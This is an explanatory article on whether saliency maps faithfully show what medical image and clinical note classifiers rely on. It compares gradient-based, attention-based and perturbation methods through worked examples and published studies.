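# Faithfulness of saliency explanations for medical image and clinical text classifiers

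## What does a saliency map claim about a clinical classifier?

A saliency map scores each part of a classifier's input, and the score is meant to show how much that part mattered to the output. In an image, the parts are pixels or small patches, and software usually overlays the scores as a heatmap. In a text, the parts are words, and those with high scores are highlighted. Some researchers call the scores attributions. Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, describe the saliency map as the most widely used kind of AI explanation in radiology. One example is the warm-coloured patch a radiologist sees on a chest scan where an AI tool has detected a nodule.

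Clinicians want saliency maps because they cannot see how a classifier reaches its prediction. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network with 6,963,081 parameters, and no doctor could work out the reason for a prediction by reading them. A saliency map instead marks parts of the input. It is faithful if the parts it marks are the parts the network used, which nobody can establish just by looking at the map.

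### What the classifiers take in and put out

A chest radiograph classifier takes in a grid of grey values and outputs one number per finding. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two typical ones. Both take a film of 320 × 320 pixels and return 14 numbers, for findings such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. Each number is a class score, or logit, which can take any value and rises with the evidence for that finding. An S-shaped function turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. If the probability exceeds a threshold set for that finding, the program flags it.

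Original films are usually about 2,000 × 3,000 pixels (Wang, Peng and colleagues, *ChestX-ray8*, 2017). At 320 × 320, the classifier receives less than 2% as many pixels, so a saliency map can mark only details that are still visible in the smaller image.

An MRI examination produces a volume, a stack of slices made up of three-dimensional voxels instead of pixels. It often produces several volumes of the same body part, taken with different scanner settings. Some classifiers take a whole volume at once, while others take one slice at a time and combine the results. The output has the same form as before, for example one class score for a malignant lesion. A saliency map of the whole input is also a volume, though a reader usually sees one slice of it.

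A discharge summary is the free-text account a hospital doctor writes when a patient leaves. Software splits it into tokens, each a common word or a piece of a rarer one, so "cardiomegaly" may become several tokens with separate saliency scores. The classifier returns a class score for each diagnosis or billing code, and there may be thousands of codes.

Most of these classifiers use one of three kinds of network. One is the convolutional network, which slides small grids of learned weights across the image. Its early layers detect edges and textures, and its later layers detect larger patterns. Chapagai and colleagues trained a common convolutional design called DenseNet-121. In their network, the last of these layers outputs a 10 × 10 grid with 1,024 values in each cell. The network averages each value across the cells, then takes a weighted sum of the 1,024 averages for each finding.

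*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, as a language model treats a word. A 320 × 320-pixel film gives 400 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The model adds a class token, from which it computes its final scores. In each layer, self-attention lets every token draw on every other, however far apart they are. A convolutional network is built to combine neighbouring pixels, whereas a vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data.

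BERT-type models apply the same architecture to text, for which it was originally developed. Developers first train the model to fill in hidden words in a large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller labelled set, such as discharge summaries with their billing codes. The original BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so developers have to truncate or split longer summaries. If they truncate a summary, the words they cut can't affect the output.

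In the usual set-up, nobody tells these networks where the disease is. Developers supply films or notes with labels and adjust the weights until the scores agree with the labels. Anything in the input that predicts the label can therefore come into use, whether or not a doctor would recognise it as a sign of disease. Four public collections of such data recur in the research:

- NIH ChestX-ray14, from Wang and colleagues, holds 112,120 frontal chest films of 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health, with labels for 14 findings that software extracted from the radiologists' reports.
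- CheXpert, which Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) presented in *CheXpert*, holds 224,316 films of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital and marks each of 14 observations as positive, negative or uncertain.
- VinDr-CXR, which Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020) described in *VinDr-CXR*, holds 18,000 films from two hospitals in Hanoi, on which 17 radiologists labelled findings and drew boxes around them.
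- MIMIC-III, from Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, holds the intensive-care records of 38,597 adults at one Boston hospital, including discharge summaries and billing codes.

MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, is much larger. It has about 365,000 patients, according to *M3*, a paper on querying patient records with language models.

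### Where the scores come from

The simplest classifier would be a weighted sum: multiply each pixel's brightness by a weight, add everything up, and call the total the class score. The size of a pixel's weight would then show how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum. But Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that close to any one image I a weighted sum approximates it:

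S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here S is the class score, b is a constant, and w is the gradient, a list with one entry per pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which the class score changes when that pixel becomes slightly brighter. For a grey image, this saliency map shows the absolute value of each entry.

Such a map is class-specific because it starts from the score of one class. A 14-finding classifier therefore has 14 maps for each chest X-ray, and the one for pneumonia may look nothing like the one for fluid around the lungs. Simonyan and colleagues used the class score instead of the probability because their network's probabilities had to sum to one, so a change in the image could raise the probability of one class merely by lowering the scores of the others.

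Many other methods also need a baseline, which is whatever replaces the part of the input being tested. To measure how much a patch of lung mattered, these methods compare the film with a version in which the patch is missing. Pixels can't simply be removed, so they are replaced with, for example, black, a blur or the average grey of the training set. In a text, the replacement may be a special mask token. The choice of baseline usually affects the result. Air appears black on a chest film, so a black square over diseased lung may look like healthy lung to the network, or may make the image unlike any it was trained on.

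Researchers commonly divide saliency methods into gradient-based and gradient-free ones. Gradient-based methods, such as Grad-CAM, the best known in radiology, compute how the class score responds to small changes in the pixels or in the network's internal values. Gradient-free methods, such as LIME, hide or alter parts of the input, run the classifier again and record how the output changes. Muhammad and Bendechache (2024), in *Unveiling the black box*, make a related distinction between model-specific methods, which depend on a network's architecture and parameters, and model-agnostic ones, which need no access to its weights. The two divisions do not match exactly. Score-CAM, for example, uses no gradients but needs the network's internal activations. SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the features, has several versions, and the one Chapagai and colleagues ran uses gradients.

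### Faithful, plausible, correct

A heatmap shown with a diagnosis raises at least three questions: whether it reflects what the model used, whether it matches what an expert would mark, and whether the diagnosis is right. Readers can easily mistake a good answer to one question for a good answer to the others.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged NLP researchers to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Both terms were already in use, and the paper's contribution was to insist that each needs its own kind of test. The paper treats a heatmap as a claim that certain parts of the input mattered more than others to the model's decision, which can be false even when the heatmap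 looks convincing.

For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, says that the explanation should identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no other regions. A map can therefore fail by omitting a region the model used or by marking one it didn't use.

Localisation is the spatial agreement between a map and a region that an expert has marked. One common score records only whether the map's brightest point falls inside the radiologist's outline. It is easy to compute when a dataset includes bounding boxes, as VinDr-CXR does, and it often serves as a measure of plausibility, but it does not measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human annotation in tests of faithfulness because annotations express what a model *should* do, and an explanation has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. When a classifier reports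 a lesion that isn't there, there is no expert box to compare the map with, even though something in the image led to the prediction.

A convincing saliency map does not show that the classifier's prediction is right. In a study by Chapagai and colleagues, between 47% and 66% of the findings that two networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital. The convolutional network's maps concentrated on the chest whether the flag was right or wrong. In both cases, the chest region typically held about 1.6 times the share of saliency it would have had if saliency were spread evenly.

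A map can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the output when content words were highlighted, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show what the model had relied on.

### A marker in the corner of the film

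Radiographers place a small metal token at the edge of the field of view to show left and right, and its appearance can differ between hospitals. Zech and colleagues pooled films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% had a pneumonia label, with films from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. The hospital's identity was therefore a strong clue to the label. Ranking the films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a random pneumonia film ranks above a random film without pneumonia, counting ties as half, so guessing scores 0.5. Besides their pneumonia network, they trained a second network only to identify the hospital. It was right on more than 99.9% of films from these two sites, and its heatmaps highlighted the token. The pneumonia network could have used the same clue, but these results don't show that it did. Later work has found other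 classifiers relying on clues of this sort.

A pneumonia classifier that relies on the token might give a Mount Sinai film a class score of 2.0, a probability of 0.88. Covering the cloudy area in the lung would lower the score only to 1.8 (probability 0.86), but covering the token would lower it to −1.5 (probability 0.18). These numbers are invented, and covering parts of an image has its own problems as a test. A faithful map of this classifier would highlight the token, even though that looks absurd, while a map that highlighted the lung would look like good radiology and mislead people about what the classifier relies on.

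Set beside a second classifier that really does use the lung, the example gives four combinations:

| The classifier uses | The map lights up | Faithful? | Plausible? | What a radiologist would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the lung | the lung | yes | yes | It found the disease (true) |
| the token | the token | yes | no | It relies on something irrelevant (true) |
| the token | the lung | no | yes | It found the disease (false) |
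| the lung | the token | no | no | It relies on something irrelevant (false) |

A radiologist who sees the lung highlighted on a saliency map cannot tell from the map whether the classifier used the lung or another part of the film. If the map highlights a token on the film instead, either the classifier or the map may be at fault, but someone at least has a reason to investigate. A plausible but unfaithful map is therefore more dangerous than one that looks wrong. Aktas and colleagues call it arguably the more concerning failure because readers cannot distinguish it from a faithful map by inspection, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that it may be the worst case when a decision depends on the explanation.

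Any row of the table can contain both correct and incorrect diagnoses. A classifier that diagnosed pneumonia on every Mount Sinai film would agree with the label on about a third of them, and a misleading map over the lung would look just as reassuring on the rest.

A saliency map that highlights a lung lesion is reassuring only if the map marks the pixels the classifier uses and the classifier uses the lesion. The second condition depends on the classifier alone, not on the map. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammography classifiers, measures the two conditions separately.

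Real classifiers may not match either of the two in the table. One network can use both the lung and the token, in proportions that vary from film to film. Traces of the hospital can also appear outside the corner of the film. When Zech and colleagues divided each film into a 7 × 7 grid, an average of 35.7 of the 49 squares were each enough, taken alone, for their network to identify the National Institutes of Health with at least 95% certainty. They suspected that the network was detecting subtle differences in how hospitals acquire, process and compress their images. A classifier could pick up such a trace from the lung. A map that highlighted the lung would then be faithful about the location, but a radiologist would still draw the wrong conclusion from it, because a heatmap shows where the classifier found something but not what it found.

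Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will ever be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that may vary across models, tasks and inputs. On that view, a hospital needs to know how far it can rely on a particular kind of saliency map when it is used with the hospital's own classifier and on films like its own.

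## How do gradient-based methods produce a map?

Every gradient-based method starts by running the classifier forward on a film or a note to get the class score. It then uses backpropagation to calculate how fast the score changes with each value in the input or an earlier layer. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers with the chain rule, multiplying one layer's rates of change by the next layer's. Developers also use it in training to adjust a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed. Some methods go back to the pixels, while Grad-CAM stops at a late layer.

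### Gradients at the pixels

Write z(x) for the class score of an input x (S in the previous section) and x_i for its i-th pixel. The plain gradient map described there is

M_i = |∂z/∂x_i|

For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute gradient among the three colour channels at each pixel. Each class needs one backward pass. Bright pixels are those where a small change moves the score most, so the map measures sensitivity. It doesn't measure contribution, because a pixel can have a steep gradient and still have added nothing to the present score. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, and *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* (Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman, 2024) points out that a reader therefore can't tell whether a pixel supports the finding or counts against it.

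Input times gradient comes closer to contribution. Its score for pixel i is

x_i × ∂z/∂x_i

In a classifier that is just a weighted sum, the gradient is the pixel's weight, and multiplying it by the pixel's brightness gives exactly what the pixel adds to the score. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that a pixel with value 0 therefore gets a value of 0 on the map, however much the network relies on it. If 0 means black, no map of this kind can highlight a black ball on a white background, and the dark air around a collapsed lung would disappear from the map of a chest film. Many programs rescale the pixels first so that 0 is a mid-grey, but then mid-grey tissue disappears instead. The map can also look sharp merely because the original image has sharp edges.

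Plain gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues found one likely reason: the derivative for a single pixel can swing widely between two images that a person cannot tell apart. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ_j ∂z/∂x, taken at x + ε_j

Each ε_j is random Gaussian noise. With a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, the maps looked better to the researchers, who had no ground truth to compare them with. Using more than 50 copies hardly changed the maps. The researchers also conceded that the speckle might be accurate, since a network could depend on scattered pixels. In that case, smoothing would make the map more plausible but less faithful.

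Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. Most convolutional networks contain ReLUs, units that pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Suppose a ReLU received the value a on the forward pass and receives the gradient g from the layer above on the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation passes g down if a is positive, and otherwise passes zero. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) pass g down only if a and g are both positive. This removes every route by which a pixel lowers the activity they want to visualise. The pictures are sharp, but the paper states that they no longer show a true gradient.

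Guided backpropagation maps also depend very little on the class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that the guided maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph were nearly identical. Medical researchers have nevertheless used the method widely. The survey by Bhati and colleagues lists applications from fetal heart ultrasound to spine MRI, as well as one study of Alzheimer's disease in which guided backpropagation showed less than other methods.

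### A diagnosis written twice

Imagine a note that mentions heart failure in the history and again in the discharge diagnosis. Let x1 and x2 be 1 if the respective mention is present and 0 if it is not, and let the classifier's output be

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2)

One mention is enough to bring the output to 1, and the second adds nothing. Researchers call this saturation. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, which is past the point where the function goes flat, so a small change in either input has no effect. The gradient is therefore zero for both mentions, although the classifier uses only the diagnosis.

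Input times gradient is zero as well. SmoothGrad hardly helps because, with noise of 20%, only about one noisy copy in 5,000 falls far enough to reach the slope. Guided backpropagation can give different scores to two networks that produce the same outputs. A developer can build f as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) or, for the same inputs, as ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The guided scores at (1, 1) are 0 and 0 in the first network. They are 1 and 1 in the second, because guided backpropagation blocks the negative gradient that would have cancelled the positive one.

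Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a one-variable version of this function to argue that the gradient at the input alone is not enough. Their method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x′, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and collects the gradients on the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂x_i dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

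For the doubled diagnosis, the baseline is (0, 0), a note with neither mention. The points on the line are (α, α), where the function equals min(1, 2α). The gradient for each mention is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by x_i − x′_i = 1 gives an attribution of 0.5 for each mention.

The two scores add up to 1, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). This holds generally, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the property completeness:

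Σ_i IG_i = z(x) − z(x′)

The attributions add up to the change in the class score because, as α increases, the score changes at the rate Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂z/∂x_i. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, and each pixel's attribution is its term in that sum. In practice, programs approximate the integral with an average over 20 to 300 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the attributions add up to the change in the score, and to use more steps if they don't.

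Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided among the inputs. A path that switches on the first mention completely before touching the second would give 1 to the first and 0 to the second, for the same total of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs. The choice is still partly a convention. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of such methods, notes that each proof of this kind fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

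Another reasonable rule is to switch the inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and average each input's effect on the output. This rule agrees with integrated gradients on the doubled diagnosis but not on min(x1, x2), the smaller of two inputs. With inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, while averaging over orders attributes 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

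Splitting the credit can also make a decisive diagnosis look minor. If a copied-forward note mentions heart failure ten times and one mention would be enough to produce the same output, each mention gets 0.1. A word that appears once and contributes 0.2 then ranks above every mention of heart failure, even though that diagnosis decided the output.

The scores also depend on the baseline. Any pixel that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero, so with a black baseline the air around a collapsed lung is again missing from the map. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. In the image they show, the rims of the lesions received positive scores and the interiors negative ones. They interpreted this as a sign that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary.

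Integrated gradients computes gradients at altered inputs, so it fits poorly into the usual division between gradient-based and perturbation methods. Bhati and colleagues, for example, classify it as a perturbation method.

### From embeddings to words

A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it cannot make the word "pneumonia" slightly more present. Text classifiers get round this in their first layer, which replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (768 of them in the smaller of the two original BERT models). The gradient exists with respect to these numbers. For a token with embedding e, backpropagation returns a vector g of the same length, and the program has to reduce it to a single score:

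| Method | Score for one token |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | the length of g, which is never negative |
| Input times gradient | e · g: multiply matching entries and add them up |
| SmoothGrad | either of these, with g averaged over copies that have noise added to the embeddings |
| Guided backpropagation | either of the first two, with g from the guided rule; only for networks with ReLUs |
| Integrated gradients | the sum of the attributions of the token's embedding entries |

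BERT-type models use a smooth curve called GELU in place of the ReLU, so the guided rule does not carry over to them directly.

The method used to reduce a word's gradient vector to a single score can change the explanation. Take a two-number embedding e = (2, −1) with gradient g = (0.5, 1.5). The length of g is about 1.58, so scoring by length would highlight the word strongly. But e · g is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so by this measure the word counts slightly against the diagnosis. To interpret a paper's "gradient saliency" results for clinical notes, readers need to know which reduction it used.

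When the software splits a word into pieces, the scores of the pieces have to be combined, usually by adding or averaging them. Adding preserves completeness for integrated gradients, but adding gradient lengths favours long medical terms because they have more pieces.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline. They acknowledge that no real token has this embedding, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector can represent a word with no importance. Using this baseline, they examined a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that it associated the name "charles" with yes/no questions.

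### Grad-CAM and the class score

Selvaraju and colleagues stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, which responds to large patterns but still keeps track of where they are. The layer's output is a set of channels. Each channel k is a grid of H × W numbers, A_k(u, v), which are high wherever the network has found a particular pattern. Grad-CAM first computes one weight per channel, the average gradient over the grid:

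α_k = (1/HW) × Σ_{u,v} ∂z/∂A_k(u, v)

It then adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part:

L(u, v) = max(0, Σ_k α_k × A_k(u, v))

Finally, the software stretches this small grid over the film, which is why Grad-CAM maps consist of soft blobs. In the DenseNet-121 of Chapagai and colleagues, each of the 100 cells covers 32 × 32 pixels. The blobs' positions are also approximate, because the numbers in each cell depend on a much wider area of the film than the square it covers.

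Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because these probably belong to other classes. Keeping them raised the error in an object-localisation test from 59.65% to 74.98%. This result supports discarding negative values to locate objects, but it provides little evidence about faithfulness.

Grad-CAM extends easily to other inputs. For CT volumes, *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) averages the gradient over depth as well as height and width. In a convolutional network for text, the grid is a single row of positions, and Grad-CAM produces one number per position without further reduction.

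For many of the networks in medical imaging, Grad-CAM simplifies to something much more basic. DenseNets and ResNets normally end with the two steps described earlier for DenseNet-121: global average pooling, then a weighted sum. With weight w_k for channel k and a constant b, called the bias, the class score is

z = b + Σ_k w_k × (1/HW) × Σ_{u,v} A_k(u, v)

Raising A_k at any one location by a small amount raises z by w_k/HW times that amount. The gradient is thus the same everywhere in the channel, and so is its average: α_k = w_k/HW. Putting this into the formula for Grad-CAM gives

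L(u, v) = (1/HW) × max(0, M(u, v)), where M(u, v) = Σ_k w_k × A_k(u, v)

M is the class activation map, which comes from an older method that works only for networks with this ending. The Grad-CAM map is the positive part of M multiplied by a constant, which disappears when the software scales the colours. Chapagai and colleagues rely on this result in their study of three hospital sites, and they checked it on eight films. The two calculations differed by at most 0.0000153 on maps that peaked at 31.25.

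Now add up the full map, negative values included, over all locations. Swapping the order of the sums in the formula for z gives

Σ_{u,v} M(u, v) = HW × (z − b)

Suppose the grid is 10 × 10, the bias is −1 and the score for pneumonia is 2. The map then sums to 300 for every film with that score, whether the values lie over the lung or over a metal token in the corner. The map is the class score spread over the grid, so it adds the location of the evidence but cannot independently confirm the score. It comes from the same channels and weights, and a confident false alarm has as large a total as an equally confident correct finding. The usual display loses even the total, because it cuts off the negative values and scales the brightest point to full colour. A borderline finding can therefore look as intense as an obvious one.

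Grad-CAM is therefore also exact in a narrow sense for such networks. Before negative values are set to zero, each cell of the map equals what its location added to the score, up to that constant factor. Many recent studies use networks of this kind. For instance, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) computes Grad-CAM on brain MRI from the last stage of a ResNet-50, which in its standard form has a pooling head.

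### Where averaging goes wrong

Other networks skip the pooling and give every location its own weight. The gradient then varies across the grid, and Grad-CAM's average erases the variation. The smallest case has one channel and two locations:

| | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient | 2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM: activation × average gradient (1) | 1 | 3 |
| HiResCAM: activation × own gradient | 2 | 0 |

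The class score here is 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 plus the bias. Location 2 does not affect the score, but Grad-CAM peaks there because the activation is high.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and proposed the replacement in the last row. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

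Σ_k A_k(u, v) × ∂z/∂A_k(u, v)

If a single linear layer follows the last convolutional layer, these products are the terms that the network adds up to get its score, so the map is correct by construction. For networks with a pooling head, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same picture. Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for either method when two or more layers follow the convolutions. HiResCAM is input times gradient applied to a hidden layer, so a saturated unit in a later layer can reduce its scores to zero, as in the doubled-diagnosis example.

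The misplacement occurs in practice. Draelos and Carin show chest CT scans on which a network predicted lung abnormalities. HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall for the same network and scans. A radiologist looking at the Grad-CAM maps would have wrongly concluded that the network was using the heart and body wall to predict lung abnormalities. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

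The two researchers also had five online workers compare the maps for each of 250 pairs of image and class from everyday photographs. For most kinds of object, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger and more focused on the object. For dogs, they called Grad-CAM's highlight bigger in 71% of answers and HiResCAM's in 14%. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with the outlines of the objects, scoring 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% on one of the two networks. Grad-CAM therefore looked better and localised better, even though HiResCAM is provably more faithful for these networks.

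### Gradients and attention in vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional grid, but its patch tokens still correspond to places in the image, so researchers apply Grad-CAM by treating the tokens as a grid. Chapagai and colleagues used a 20 × 20 grid of patch tokens taken from the input to the last attention layer. After that layer, the patch tokens' gradients are zero because the tokens can no longer influence the class token, which alone determines the scores. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) computes both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM at the same point in the DINOv2 transformer. Neither the pooling identity nor the guarantee for HiResCAM holds in such a network.

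Two other methods use the attention weights, which record how much each token draws on every other. Attention weights alone are the same for all classes, and a high weight may carry evidence against a finding. The remedy is to multiply each weight by its gradient and drop the negative products. Write a(i, j) for the weight with which token i draws on token j in one attention head, one of several sets of weights that a layer computes in parallel:

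G(i, j) = max(0, a(i, j) × ∂z/∂a(i, j))

Suppose the class token gives 70% of its attention to a patch over a rib and 30% to a patch over a nodule, and the gradients for the class "nodule" are −1 and 2, respectively. Multiplying attention by gradient gives −0.7 for the rib and 0.6 for the nodule. The method then sets negative products to zero, so the rib scores 0 and the nodule 0.6, although the rib received more attention.

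Grad-SAM averages these products over all heads and layers, so a patch scores high if many tokens drew on it in ways that raised the class score. Gradient Attention Rollout instead follows the information from layer to layer. It averages G over the heads of each layer, adds the identity matrix I (which stands for the connections that carry a token forward unchanged) and multiplies the results for layers 1 to N:

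R = (I + G_N) × … × (I + G_2) × (I + G_1)

The map is the row of R that belongs to the class token. If a patch over the nodule passes information to a neighbouring patch in an early layer, and that neighbour passes it to the class token in a later one, the nodule still receives weight in the map. Implementations differ in details such as whether they rescale the rows, but all of them leave out the layers between the attention steps, which transform each token's representation.

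*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compares these methods on 116 breast MRI samples by blocking the highest-ranked patches first and recording how fast the classifier's confidence falls. The score is the area under the confidence curve, so lower is better, and a random order scores 0.512. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout both scored 0.336, Grad-SAM 0.412 and HiResCAM 0.417. HiResCAM has the better proof for convolutional networks, but it did clearly worse than Grad-CAM, which it was meant to replace. However, the comparison used a single transformer whose accuracy was only 57%.

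The study also tested versions of the gradient methods that average the maps over all classes. With this averaging, Gradient Attention Rollout fell to 0.409, close to the 0.407 for the last layer's attention weights without any gradient. Much of the gradient's contribution to these maps therefore seems to come from selecting a class.

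## How do gradient-free methods and attention produce a map?

A hospital that buys a classifier as a sealed program cannot compute gradients because it has no access to the network's weights. It can still use occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP, which need only the program's outputs for altered images or notes. These methods differ in which parts of the input they hide together and in how they turn the outputs into scores. Most of the computation goes into model calls, which are single runs of the classifier.

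### Occlusion

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. They wanted to know whether the network had found the object or was relying on its surroundings. The score of a patch P is the drop in output when the square covers it:

O(P) = z(x) − z(x with P replaced by the baseline)

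In a note, the part is usually one token.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) compares its own method with occlusion, moving a square of 64 × 64 pixels across images of 224 × 224 pixels in steps of 8 pixels. This takes 441 model calls, one for each of the 21 × 21 positions, plus one for the intact image. Steps of one pixel would require 25,921 positions. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) trains a coding model on discharge summaries that average 1,485 tokens, so hiding each token in turn takes about 1,500 calls per summary. However, each call returns the scores for all findings or codes, so the same calls yield a map for every class. Bhati and colleagues, whose survey includes a use of occlusion on retinal scans, call the amount of computation a major limitation.

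The map depends on the baseline and the size of the patch. A small patch may leave enough of a lesion visible for the classifier to detect it, while a large one hides healthy tissue too. Petsiuk and colleagues observed that a good classifier can usually infer a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring may make an important region look unimportant. A plain grey patch removes more information but adds sharp edges.

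Occlusion also fails on the note that mentions heart failure twice, where the output was min(1, x1 + x2). The output is 1 with both mentions present and stays at 1 if either one is removed, so each mention scores 1 − 1 = 0, even though removing both would lower the output to 0. The plain gradient also gave zeros, because a small change to either mention had no effect.

The reverse happens when a classifier needs two things at once. For example, a code for diabetic kidney disease might require the note to mention both diabetes and kidney disease. The output is x1 × x2, which is 1 only if both mentions are present. Removing either brings it to 0, so occlusion gives each a score of 1. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing that mention alone, but the two can't be read as shares of the output, because they add up to 2 and the output is only 1.

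Fluid at the base of both lungs on a chest film can cause the same problem as the repeated diagnosis. If the fluid on either side is enough for the classifier to flag an effusion, the occlusion map may leave both sides dark, and a radiologist could conclude that the classifier did not use the fluid. Zech and colleagues' hospital-recognition network is probably an extreme case. It could identify the hospital from most single squares of a film, so covering any one square would probably have changed little.

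Hiding tokens two at a time would detect a diagnosis that appears twice, but a 1,485-token summary has about 1.1 million pairs, and this method would still miss a diagnosis that the doctor wrote three times.

### RISE

Petsiuk and colleagues hide many parts at once, at random. Their program draws a 7 × 7 grid, keeps each cell with probability p = 0.5, enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, and shifts it by a random amount. It multiplies the image by this mask, which turns hidden areas black, and records the probability f of the chosen class. After N masks, the score of pixel λ is

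S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N × p)) × Σ_i f(x ⊙ M_i) × M_i(λ)

where x ⊙ M_i is the image under mask i and M_i(λ) is how visible the pixel was, from 0 to 1. Soft edges aside, this is the average output over the masks that left the pixel visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows.

In the note with two mentions of heart failure, the output is 1 whenever either mention is visible, so both mentions score 1. But an irrelevant word scores 0.75, because three in four random masks leave at least one mention visible. RISE scores therefore have no natural zero, and only the differences between them are meaningful. For the code that needs two diagnoses, the mention of each diagnosis scores 0.5 and an irrelevant word scores 0.25. The gap is 0.25 in both notes, so the two maps look the same once the software stretches the colours to full range.

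Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, so RISE takes far more computation than the sliding square. With too few masks the map is speckled, partly because the formula divides by the expected number of times a pixel is visible. A pixel that happens to be visible more often therefore gets a higher score. The coarse grid also limits detail. Its cells are 32 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, so a small nodule shares much of its score with the tissue around it.

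### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the classifier with a simple model that behaves similarly for inputs close to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into features that a person can understand. For images these are superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels, and for text they are words. The program then makes copies of the input with random features switched off, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a weighted sum g to the outputs by minimising

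Σ π(z′) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which features it kept. The factor π(z′) = exp(−D²/σ²) makes copies count less as their distance D from the original grows, and σ sets how quickly their influence falls. The program keeps only a limited number of features, and their weights in g are the saliency scores.

The width σ can greatly change the weights LIME assigns. If a text mentions a diagnosis twice, removing neither, one or both mentions gives four possible copies. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum gives each mention a weight of 0.5, whether either mention is enough for the classification or both are necessary. If σ is very small, the copy with both mentions removed hardly counts, and LIME comes close to occlusion, with weights near 0 when either mention is enough and near 1 when both are necessary. A linear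 model can't reproduce either function exactly, and with equal weighting it misses each of the four outputs by 0.25. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this error on the altered copies and showing it to the user.

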